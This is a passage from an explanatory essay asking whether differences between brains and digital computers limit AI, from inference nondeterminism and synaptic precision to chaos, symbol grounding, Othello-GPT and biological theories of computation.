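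A different token can matter a great deal when the model controls other software. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. It asks a question in one run, looks up the account in another, and suggests passing the case to a person in a third. Fixing the seed would not make these runs identical if the customer database had changed between them.

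Even at a temperature of zero, commercial language models often give different answers to the same question. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

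A language model's answer to one person can depend on how busy the service is. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and its software adds the numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's parallel processors finished at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that the model's calculations usually give identical results when a server repeats them with identical requests.

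To measure this effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

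The fix slows models down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported an average slowdown of about 34% with a different serving system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that exact repeatability in large models is "a tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit.

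Variable output alone can't show whether a brain or a machine is deterministic. A busy server's changing answers look like noise to the user, although the server is following its instructions exactly. Similarly, a neuroscientist recording from one cell may see what looks like noise because the cell is responding to inputs that the electrode doesn't pick up.

### How many digits?

Precision can also mean how finely a system stores a quantity. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated this for synapses. They searched electron-microscope reconstructions of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, for places where one axon made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had the same history of spikes, so their strengths should match if experience sets them precisely.

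They matched closely. The researchers measured the spines, the small knobs on which the synapses sit, because a spine's size is a good guide to the strength of its synapse. Within a pair, volume typically varied by only 8.3% of the average, while volumes across all the synapses differed by a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Storing one of 26 values takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. The estimate is based on about twenty pairs and depends on the cut-off. Requiring 76% accuracy gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A later analysis by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found 24 sizes and estimated the information at between 4.1 and 4.59 bits.

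It may seem odd that an unreliable synapse can have such a well-controlled size. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the cell averages over many spikes. If each spike has a probability p of causing a release, the number of spikes needed to bring the relative variation down to CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

For p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, n is about 1,300 spikes, which takes nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5, n is about 145, which takes under two and a half minutes. These are minimum times, because the formula includes only one source of noise. The synapse therefore has a consistent long-run strength even though single events at it are haphazard.

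Artificial networks don't need many digits either. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The 170 AI chips surveyed in *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) include some that work with 4- and 8-bit whole numbers, and these are among the chips that need the least energy per operation. Rounding to 4 bits changes each calculation slightly. The example unit from earlier, with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, had an output of 0.6. If the 16 available weights are the multiples of 0.125 from −1 to 0.875, the unit's weights become 0.75 and −0.375, and its output becomes 0.5625, an error of about 6%. In a large network, many such errors partly cancel.

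Engineers usually keep more digits for training, because rounding would otherwise erase the small adjustments to each weight. A 4.7-bit synapse is also not equivalent to a 5-bit weight, because a synapse does more than multiply. Still, a network that works well with only 16 possible values per weight doesn't fit the contrast between exact machines and approximate brains, even though the chip does exact arithmetic on the rounded numbers.

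### Reliable results from unreliable parts

A system can be reliable even if its parts are noisy. John von Neumann gave the classic treatment of this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The basic idea is to have several parts do the same job and take a majority vote of their outputs.

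Suppose each part gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and that the parts fail independently. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two parts fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. For a majority of five, at least three parts have to fail:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

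This is about 0.86%. With eleven parts the error rate is about 0.03%.

The calculation assumes a perfect vote counter. If the counter is wrong 10% of the time, the three-part system fails when the majority is wrong and the counter reports it correctly, or when the majority is right and the counter reports it incorrectly. The chance of failure is then 0.028 × 0.9 + 0.972 × 0.1, or about 12.2%, which is worse than the 10% for a single part. Von Neumann's solution was to replace the single final counter with many unreliable voting units at each stage. Each signal travels along a bundle of many lines and counts as a 1 if nearly all of them carry a 1. The voting units sample the bundle and correct the lines that have gone wrong. If each unit's error rate is low enough, thicker bundles can make the chance of failure as small as the designer likes.

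Von Neumann proved that a reliable whole could be made from unreliable parts, but his scheme was not a realistic model of the nervous system. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings" because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

Brains do seem to use redundancy in a looser way. When a neuron adds up 100 inputs that carry the same signal with independent noise, the signal grows 100 times but the noise only 10 times, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* suggests that such averaging is the most probable reason some cortical neurons respond with millisecond precision despite their unreliable synapses. Averaging works much less well when the inputs share noise, as they often do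 in the cortex.

So noisy neurons do not by themselves show that the mind is noisy. In Marr's terms, noise in the material may or may not affect the procedure. In mental arithmetic, some unreliability evidently does affect the result, since people make mistakes when they add long columns of figures.

### Imitating a noisy system with an exact one

Turing considered the objection that a digital machine cannot imitate the nervous system. The nervous system varies continuously instead of jumping between separate states, and a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the neuron's output.

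Turing agreed that the two kinds of machine differ, but denied that the difference would show up in the imitation game, his test in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He gave the example of a differential analyser, an analog machine for solving equations. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print, but it could give "the right sort of answer". Asked for π, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

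In this reply, Turing claimed only that the digital computer's answers would have the same pattern as the analyser's, not that the two machines work alike. The reply depends on someone being able to find out what the pattern is, which is easy for π and much harder for conversation.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that exact machinery has an advantage, because precise operations can emulate noisy ones far more easily than the reverse. He makes this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue criticizing forecasts that use the brain as a benchmark. His example is 16-bit addition, such as 16,986 + 11,398. Some arrangement of neurons could surely do this more efficiently than a person does in their head, but he thinks it would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are noisier.

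The example is convincing but limited. A simple 16-bit adder needs a few hundred transistors and gives the right answer, 28,384, practically every time. Neurons would need redundancy to be as reliable, as in von Neumann's bundles. Conversely, an exact machine can imitate an unreliable synapse by drawing a random number and releasing the simulated transmitter only if the number is below, say, 0.2.

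But the asymmetry holds most clearly for tasks that need exact answers. When a rough answer will do, a physical process can be more efficient than a digital imitation of it. Ulmann and colleagues describe analog computers that solve sets of linked equations in microseconds, because all their parts work at once without fetching instructions. A digital machine has to calculate every small step. If the brain gets some of its results from continuous physical processes like these, imitating each one in detail could take a lot of computation, even though each random draw takes little. Yudkowsky would answer that a machine only has to do the brain's job, by whatever method suits the chip. That may well be right, but the adder example alone doesn't show that engineers can design such a machine.

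### Chaos and the weather

The most serious objection combines continuity with chaos. A digital computer stores a limited number of digits, so its starting values for a continuous system are slightly wrong. If the system is chaotic, these small errors grow quickly until the simulation no longer matches it. If the brain is continuous and chaotic, no digital computer can follow exactly what it does.

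The problem appears even in a simple rule: double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. If two sequences start at 0.300000 and 0.300001, the gap between them doubles at every step. It is still only about 0.001 after ten steps, but after nineteen it is about 0.52, and the sequences no longer resemble each other. Each additional decimal place of precision delays this by only three or four steps.

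In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) accept that digital computers cannot reproduce the exact path of a continuous chaotic system. But they argue that the system's behaviour stays within a limited set of patterns, called an attractor, and that a simulation can leave the original path while keeping the same long-run statistics. In their example, no computer can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but weather and climate models reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes, and their calm eyes.

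Klatzmann and Doerig are writing about consciousness, and they say only that computers may be able to capture what matters for it. Their reply is stronger when applied to performance, because human-level AI has to plan or translate as well as people do, but it doesn't have to have the same thoughts in the same order as a particular person.

However, a simulation does not always preserve the statistics. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting number produces a sequence that spends equal time in each tenth of the range. But if a computer keeps only 50 binary digits, each doubling moves them one place to the left, and the computer fills the empty place at the end with a 0. After at most 50 steps only zeros are left, and the simulation stays at 0. If the computer fills the empty place with a random digit instead, the simulation again visits every part of the range equally. Modellers therefore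 have to check that a simulation keeps the right statistics. Meteorologists can check theirs against more than a century of weather records, but nobody has comparable records for a whole brain.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, partly tested whether cortex restarted from the same state behaves the same way, using a detailed digital model of a small piece of rat cortex. The model had 31,346 neurons, about 36 million synapses and random transmitter release. They saved its complete state, then restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between the two runs was more than half as large as that between unrelated runs. When they removed the randomness and added a single spike to one neuron, the runs still drifted apart, though more slowly, so the circuit was chaotic as well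 as noisy.

Yet when the model received weak input like the signals that reach the cortex from the senses, its neurons could respond with spikes whose timing was repeatable to within milliseconds. Chaos dominated the circuit's spontaneous activity, but a stimulus could briefly override it. The result comes from a model, but the researchers set the model's noise to match laboratory measurements, and the result fits what Mainen and Sejnowski saw in single cells.

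The restarted runs also reveal a tension in the critic's case. If real cortex behaves like the model, a brain returned to exactly the same state would not repeat its own path either, because molecular noise would push it onto another within a fraction of a second. So no skill that a person can rely on from day to day could depend on following one exact path. Noise also undermines the appeal to unlimited precision, because a brain cannot use the tenth decimal place of a voltage that jitters by 1%.

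A computer copy of a particular person could at best think the kinds of things the original would have thought, with about the right probabilities, rather than exactly what the original would have thought next. Forecasts of machines that match people's work require less than that, because a machine can do the work well without resembling any particular person.

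## Meaning and understanding

Premise 2 contrasts computers, which follow algorithms, with minds, which aim at meanings. This raises the possibility that a machine could do a person's work well without meaning anything by it. But a schoolchild doing long division follows an algorithm and also aims at meanings, so the premise must make the stronger claim that a computer only follows its algorithm and that nothing inside it is about anything.

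Terrence Deacon, whose book Ogilvy relied on, comes close to giving the definition of meaning that Ogilvy's column lacks. He defines information, in the full sense of the word, as "about something for something toward some end". Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, put this definition at the centre of their case against human-level AI. When a hare smells a fox, the smell is about the fox, it matters to the hare, and the hare's end is to stay alive. Philosophers call the first part intentionality, or aboutness, and few physical things seem to have it. In his review of Deacon's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a tree's rings indicate its age but aren't about its age.

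### Where purposes come from

Deacon's *Incomplete Nature* (2012) tries to explain how things with ends of their own could arise from matter that has none. Logan's *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon’s Incomplete Nature* (2012) summarises his three-stage answer. In the first stage, heat spreads and order decays. In the second, a flow of energy creates order. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated steadily from below forms a regular pattern of cells, but the pattern does nothing to maintain the heat.

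In the third stage, which Deacon calls teleodynamics, two self-organising processes sustain each other. He imagines a set of molecules that speed up one another's formation and produce the material for a shell, which assembles itself much as the coat of a virus does. The shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart. Together they form a unit that can repair itself and even, in a minimal way, copy itself. Things can go well or badly for such a unit, so it has an end of its own. Deacon thinks that even a bacterium is a self in this sense.

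Deacon thinks an organism's purposes arise within it, while a computer's come from the people who made it. The blog post *Organisms vs Machines* (2022) quotes his reasons at length. Engineers build machines from regular, inflexible parts so that small random disturbances make no difference, whereas organisms constantly break down, rebuild themselves and generate their own regularity. Deacon compares the computer to a golem, which carries out its maker's orders literally and has no inner life with which to judge them.

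This sketches one way purposes could begin, but Deacon would need a further argument to show that it is the only way. Fodor, who admitted to skipping parts of the book, also suspected that its argument was circular. For example, Deacon says that a certain tension in the brain is "experienced as" emotion, but experiencing one thing as another already involves aboutness, which the theory is supposed to explain. Fodor agreed with Deacon that a computation on its own isn't about anything, but for a different reason. He suggested that it has no causal links to the things it might be about. He wrote that a computer can't think about the weather, but that perhaps a robot could if its computer were properly connected to its body and its body to the world.

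### Shannon's measure

Braga and Logan use Deacon's account to argue that no computer can ever match a human being. In their view, a computer has no self, so nothing in it is *for* anyone, and it has only what they call Shannon information. Without a self, it also has no purposes or emotions, and therefore no curiosity, imagination or judgement, which they consider essential to intelligence.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published his measure in 1948. If a source sends message i with probability pᵢ, the average information per message, in bits, is

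H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon's formula for information uses only probabilities. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether heads stands for "attack at dawn" or "buy some milk". A string of random letters carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per letter, while ordinary English carries only about one, because readers can guess much of what comes next. By this measure, random letters contain more information than a passage of *Hamlet* of the same length. Shannon wrote that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending them.

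But a measure that doesn't account for meaning can't show that meaning is absent. Engineers can apply the same formula to a telephone call between two friends, who mean what they say. Braga and Logan's "only" therefore depends entirely on the claim that computers have no self.

The formula is closely connected to language models, whose training loss, −log p, is Shannon's measure of how surprising the next token was. A critic can fairly say that the main phase of training rewards prediction and does not measure meaning. Researchers can partly investigate, by examining a network's internals, whether it still develops states that are about something because such states help it to predict.

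### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that running a program doesn't produce understanding is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that the man lacks.

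He later set out the reasoning as three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols by shape.
2. Minds have contents: their thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to give them content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The room is there to support the third premise.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

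A defender can reply that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, because he would be running a process whose workings he doesn't understand. The process would also be enormous. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, the man would take over 6,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could rightly say that slowness makes no difference in principle, but few people can have reliable intuitions about what a process on this scale would or wouldn't understand as a whole.

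Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. He also pointed out that these defenders give up the claim he was attacking, that the right program is sufficient by itself. He was right about that, but the concession matters little for forecasts, because engineers can connect a program to a camera. Fodor's suggestion about the weather is a version of the robot reply.

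### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related argument about what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find more unfamiliar symbols in every definition, and nothing to connect any of them to an actual horse or tree. Harnad thought that traditional AI programs, which work with symbols and explicit rules, were in this position, and that their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

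*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, whether or not the system understands anything, and he thought the problem was solvable. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to what the system senses, using neural networks that learn to sort objects into categories. A system with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

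Language models turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. These vectors aren't symbols in Harnad's sense, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this doesn't obviously help, since a model that has learned only from text seems to be stuck on "a carousel of numbers, rather than symbols".

Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case against language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

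Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't have learned meanings, because meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has had access only to forms. They also conclude that it could manage small talk but would fail when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it knows nothing about coconuts or rope.

Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. Models have an advantage over the octopus, which overheard only two people, because their training text contains many descriptions of catapults and coconuts. Their success therefore counts against the prediction but not against the premises about meaning. Bender and Koller could still say that the model has learned what people write about catapults without knowing what a catapult is.

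### How words get their reference

Defenders of language models can challenge the assumption that meaning requires direct contact with things, for example by arguing that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. Someone who correctly infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and makes similar inferences elsewhere, arguably understands the word "and" completely. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture much of meaning in this way, because their internal states reflect how concepts relate to one another.

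Role in reasoning alone does not seem enough to explain the meaning of words that name things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences, but the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that role in reasoning can explain the meaning of at most a small set of words, such as "and".

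Putnam's example also suggests that a word's history fixes what it refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to AI. Suppose some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail doesn't refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Now suppose that Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano, reads the same sentence in a short article and repeats it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. He referred to Peano even though his one substantial belief about him is wrong, because a chain of use connects the name through other speakers back to Peano himself.

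A language model gets its words from the same chain. People wrote its training text to refer to things, so the text is more than a collection of shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world does not in itself prevent its words from referring. They give the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his words referred to things he had never seen.

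Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the words, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a serious objection. It points out that, according to Saul Kripke, who helped to found this theory of reference, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Luke has that intention, but it is far from clear that a language model has any intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without any explicit thoughts about how their community uses words, so an implicit intention must be enough. They leave open whether a model can have even that. The comparison with Izzy doesn't help to decide it, because Izzy is a person and readers will naturally assume that he has intentions.

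Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the question of intentions by starting with states inside the system. In the journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions for such a state to be about something. It must carry information about that thing through some causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function. Some cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges, and evolution and learning kept them because detecting edges helps an animal find its way around. The second condition also makes mistakes possible. Smoke can't be wrong about fire because it has no function to fail at, but these cells are wrong when certain drawings make them respond where no edge exists.

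Text gives a model the causal chain, since the people who wrote it were responding to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute the selection mainly to the later phase of training, in which developers reward accurate answers. Suppose a model often names Sydney as the capital of Australia and training corrects it to Canberra. The training strengthens whatever internal states help produce the right answer, which is right because of a fact about Australia. They also argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, which depends on the history of the states. In a 2026 blog post, they note that some recent robot models learn from images, words and movements together, so training selects states because they help the robot act successfully. Such a robot fits Fodor's suggestion better than a text model attached to a robot arm does.

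Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link between a representation and the thing it represents is the right issue, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose settings engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. If one accepts that a thermostat represents temperature in a very thin sense, then representation is a much smaller achievement than "meaning" suggests.

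These accounts also cover only part of Deacon's definition. If they succeed, they show that a model's states are *about* something and perhaps have a function, but not that anything matters to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand language or have minds.

### What a network can learn from lists of moves

Experiments on board games provide the clearest evidence about what prediction alone can produce. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from where it was made. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million lists of legal moves. The lists named the squares played, in order, without rules, pictures or disc colours. After training, the model's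 top choice for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

To find out how, the researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's internal numbers. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. With an untrained model, the same method misclassified roughly a quarter.

The model might have held the information without using it, so the researchers altered the internal numbers to make the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions then largely switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. So Othello-GPT tracks the board and uses it to choose moves. In a follow-up the same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to whoever is about to move, and that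 a much simpler probe can read them in those terms.

Other networks predict well but represent the structure underlying their data less accurately. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, and performance fell when the researchers forced detours. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers fitted different, incorrect laws for different samples of data rather than Newton's law of gravity.

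So a network can form an internal model of what its data describe, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that it has. Othello is an especially favourable case because the moves completely determine the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only tentatively that prediction alone can ground a representation, and they think this is most plausible in domains with formal rules.

Othello-GPT's success doesn't show that it means anything by the structure it models. If the 60 playable squares were instead seats in a theatre, and people there changed hats according to the rules of Othello, the same lists of moves would describe the theatre, and training would produce exactly the same network. Nothing inside the network singles out discs rather than hats, just as nothing in the heads of people on Twin Earth singled out XYZ rather than H2O. If the network's states are about Othello, that is because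 of their history. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the model cares about winning, and nobody trained it to win.

Othello-GPT counts against premise 2 in its simple form. It runs on an algorithm, yet the best explanation of its moves includes a state that tracks the board, so "it only follows an algorithm" is an incomplete description of how it works.

### From meaning to ability

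Saying that a machine doesn't mean anything by its output is different from saying that it can't do a task. Searle makes only the first claim. He stipulates that his Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker, so his argument can't show that a machine would answer badly. Harnad's grounding argument also concerns meaning, and he expected hybrid systems to solve the grounding problem. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes the first claim in its title. A forecaster who is interested only in what machines will be able to do could accept all three arguments without changing any predicted dates.

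Bender and Koller make both claims, at least for some tasks, which is why the catapult question was a useful test. Braga and Logan make both about intelligence in general, and say that no computer can ever duplicate human intelligence. They admit that they chose their list of essential human qualities subjectively. If intelligence by definition includes *feeling* curious, a machine without feelings isn't intelligent, but we can't infer from this whether it could make a discovery.

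Deacon is harder to place. Ogilvy counts him among those who think AI will never rival human cognition, but in *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*, an interview with The Trajectory, he mainly makes the first claim. He argues that language models convincingly simulate language without wanting anything, knowing anything or caring about what is true. *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025) compares the models to DNA, which preserves useful patterns but does nothing outside a living cell. It describes their contents as "fossils" of meaning, which become meaningful again only when people interpret them. It adds that the models' importance doesn't lie in rivalling human intelligence, which is more a judgement about their value than a limit on their performance. The golem comparison even assumes that the models have considerable ability,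 since a golem is dangerous only if it can do things.

To get from the first claim to the second, a critic must also assume that some tasks are possible only for a system that means something. Braga and Logan make such an assumption when they say that curious behaviour is impossible without the emotion of curiosity. Their own example of IBM's Watson shows why such assumptions need testing. They complain that Watson had no idea what its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* meant and didn't celebrate its victory, but it still beat the human champion. Deacon's theory also separates meaning from ability, because it holds that a bacterium has ends of its own and a pocket calculator doesn't, though only the calculator can add.

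Deacon's remark about truth suggests a more promising premise. A system that doesn't care what is true might repeat a mistake whenever its training text contains the mistake more often than the correction. If so, the lack of meaning would make its work unreliable, which would matter for forecasts of which jobs machines could take over. But developers can reward accuracy even if the model doesn't care about it, and forecasters can check how well this has worked by counting the model's errors.

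## Living tissue, bodies and energy

Premise 3, which contrasts unambiguous code running on hardware with neurons in a chemical bath, is accurate as biology. A brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, but it omits much of what the tissue does. The premise counts against AI forecasts only if the omitted processes affect how well a brain performs its tasks and a machine has no other way to get the same result.

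### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. They matter for performance. Eve Marder and other biologists have shown that different neuromodulators make the circuit of about thirty neurons that drives a crab's stomach muscles produce different rhythms. In people, the death of dopamine-producing cells causes the slow movement of Parkinson's disease, and a drug that the brain converts into dopamine can relieve it. Hormones often act more slowly, over minutes or hours.

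*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the head of the roundworm *C. elegans* and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the worm's wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

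Glia, the brain's other main cells, are about as numerous as neurons. They feed neurons, insulate axons and clear away used neurotransmitter, and at least some of them also influence behaviour. Yu Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that young zebrafish give up swimming when it fails to move them forward, and that activity in certain glia builds up with each failed attempt until the fish stops. When the researchers disabled those cells, the fish kept trying. A running count of failures is easy to add to a computer program, but how much glia contribute to human reasoning is unknown.

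Dendrites, the branching fibres that collect a neuron's signals, also calculate. A single artificial unit, which adds up weighted inputs, can't respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on, because if each input is enough to activate it alone, both together activate it even more. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded dendrites in human tissue from brain surgery and found electrical spikes that were largest at moderate input and shrank as the input grew. In a model, these spikes allowed one neuron to solve the problem. Dendrites also affect behaviour, since mice became worse at detecting a faint touch to a whisker when Naoya Takahashi and colleagues (2016) suppressed activity in the animals' dendrites.

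David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers of units to do it well. This is evidence against equating one neuron with one artificial unit, but it also shows that enough artificial units can do what the modelled neuron does.

The evidence on electric fields is thinner. Active neurons create weak fields around them, and in slices of cortex, fields of this strength can change when nearby cells spike. Nobody has shown that an animal needs this effect to perform a task.

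A person faints within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, and a laptop also stops without electricity. But metabolism may also affect the brain's signals themselves. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that neurons fire some spikes to use up energy and so prevent a build-up of damaging by-products. If so, those spikes serve partly to protect the neuron, and a machine with no such by-products might do without them.

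Living tissue also constantly rebuilds itself. Synapses form and disappear, which matters for learning. Most proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, yet memories can last for decades. A memory therefore probably depends on a pattern that the cells maintain rather than on particular molecules.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful copy of a brain would need. But a machine may not need everything a brain needs. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that addition in the brain also depends on living cells, yet calculators can add without them.

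### Levels that don't come apart

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have built a theory on this complexity, which they call biological computationalism. A summary in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) gives three properties of the computation they think brains perform:

1. It is hybrid. Separate events, such as spikes, arise from continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and change them in turn.
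2. Its scales are inseparable. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all affect one another, so no boundary divides the algorithm from the material that runs it.
3. It is grounded in metabolism. The brain's tight energy budget shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

A digital computer separates software from hardware much more cleanly than a brain does. A spreadsheet gives the same totals on two laptops with different chips, and its programmer doesn't need to know about transistors. Milinkovic and Aru say that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", so changing the material changes the computation.

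If they are right, premise 4 gains support, because brains and computers would differ in procedure as well as in material. But entangled levels also occur outside living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure programmable silicon chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on their components' distance from the chip's power supply, and others on room temperature. Engineers deliberately keep the layers of ordinary computers separate, but nothing about evolution required that separation.

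Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness. They doubt that larger digital systems will produce a mind, but "not because digital systems can't become more capable". They accept that a new kind of hardware might have all three properties without being alive.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism, a term Searle had used in a slightly different sense. Part of his case is that people too readily assume the right computation would be enough for consciousness. Like Brette, he finds no sharp division between software and hardware in the brain, and he cites Geoffrey Hinton's idea of computation that cannot outlive the hardware it runs on.

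Seth's positive argument starts from perception. The brain has no direct access to the causes of its sensory signals, so it predicts them and corrects the predictions when they fail. It does the same for signals from inside the body, but mainly to keep the body in a state it can survive. Seth thinks emotions and the experience of being a self arise from this regulation.

Seth then extends the idea of regulation to individual cells, since each neuron also has to keep itself alive. It continually makes its own parts, a property called autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but not itself. Seth links this self-maintenance to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems resist disorder. He concludes that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course.

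Parts of the argument are disputed. Seth acknowledges that researchers still debate the free energy principle. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Thompson's chips are a small example of such a property outside living systems.

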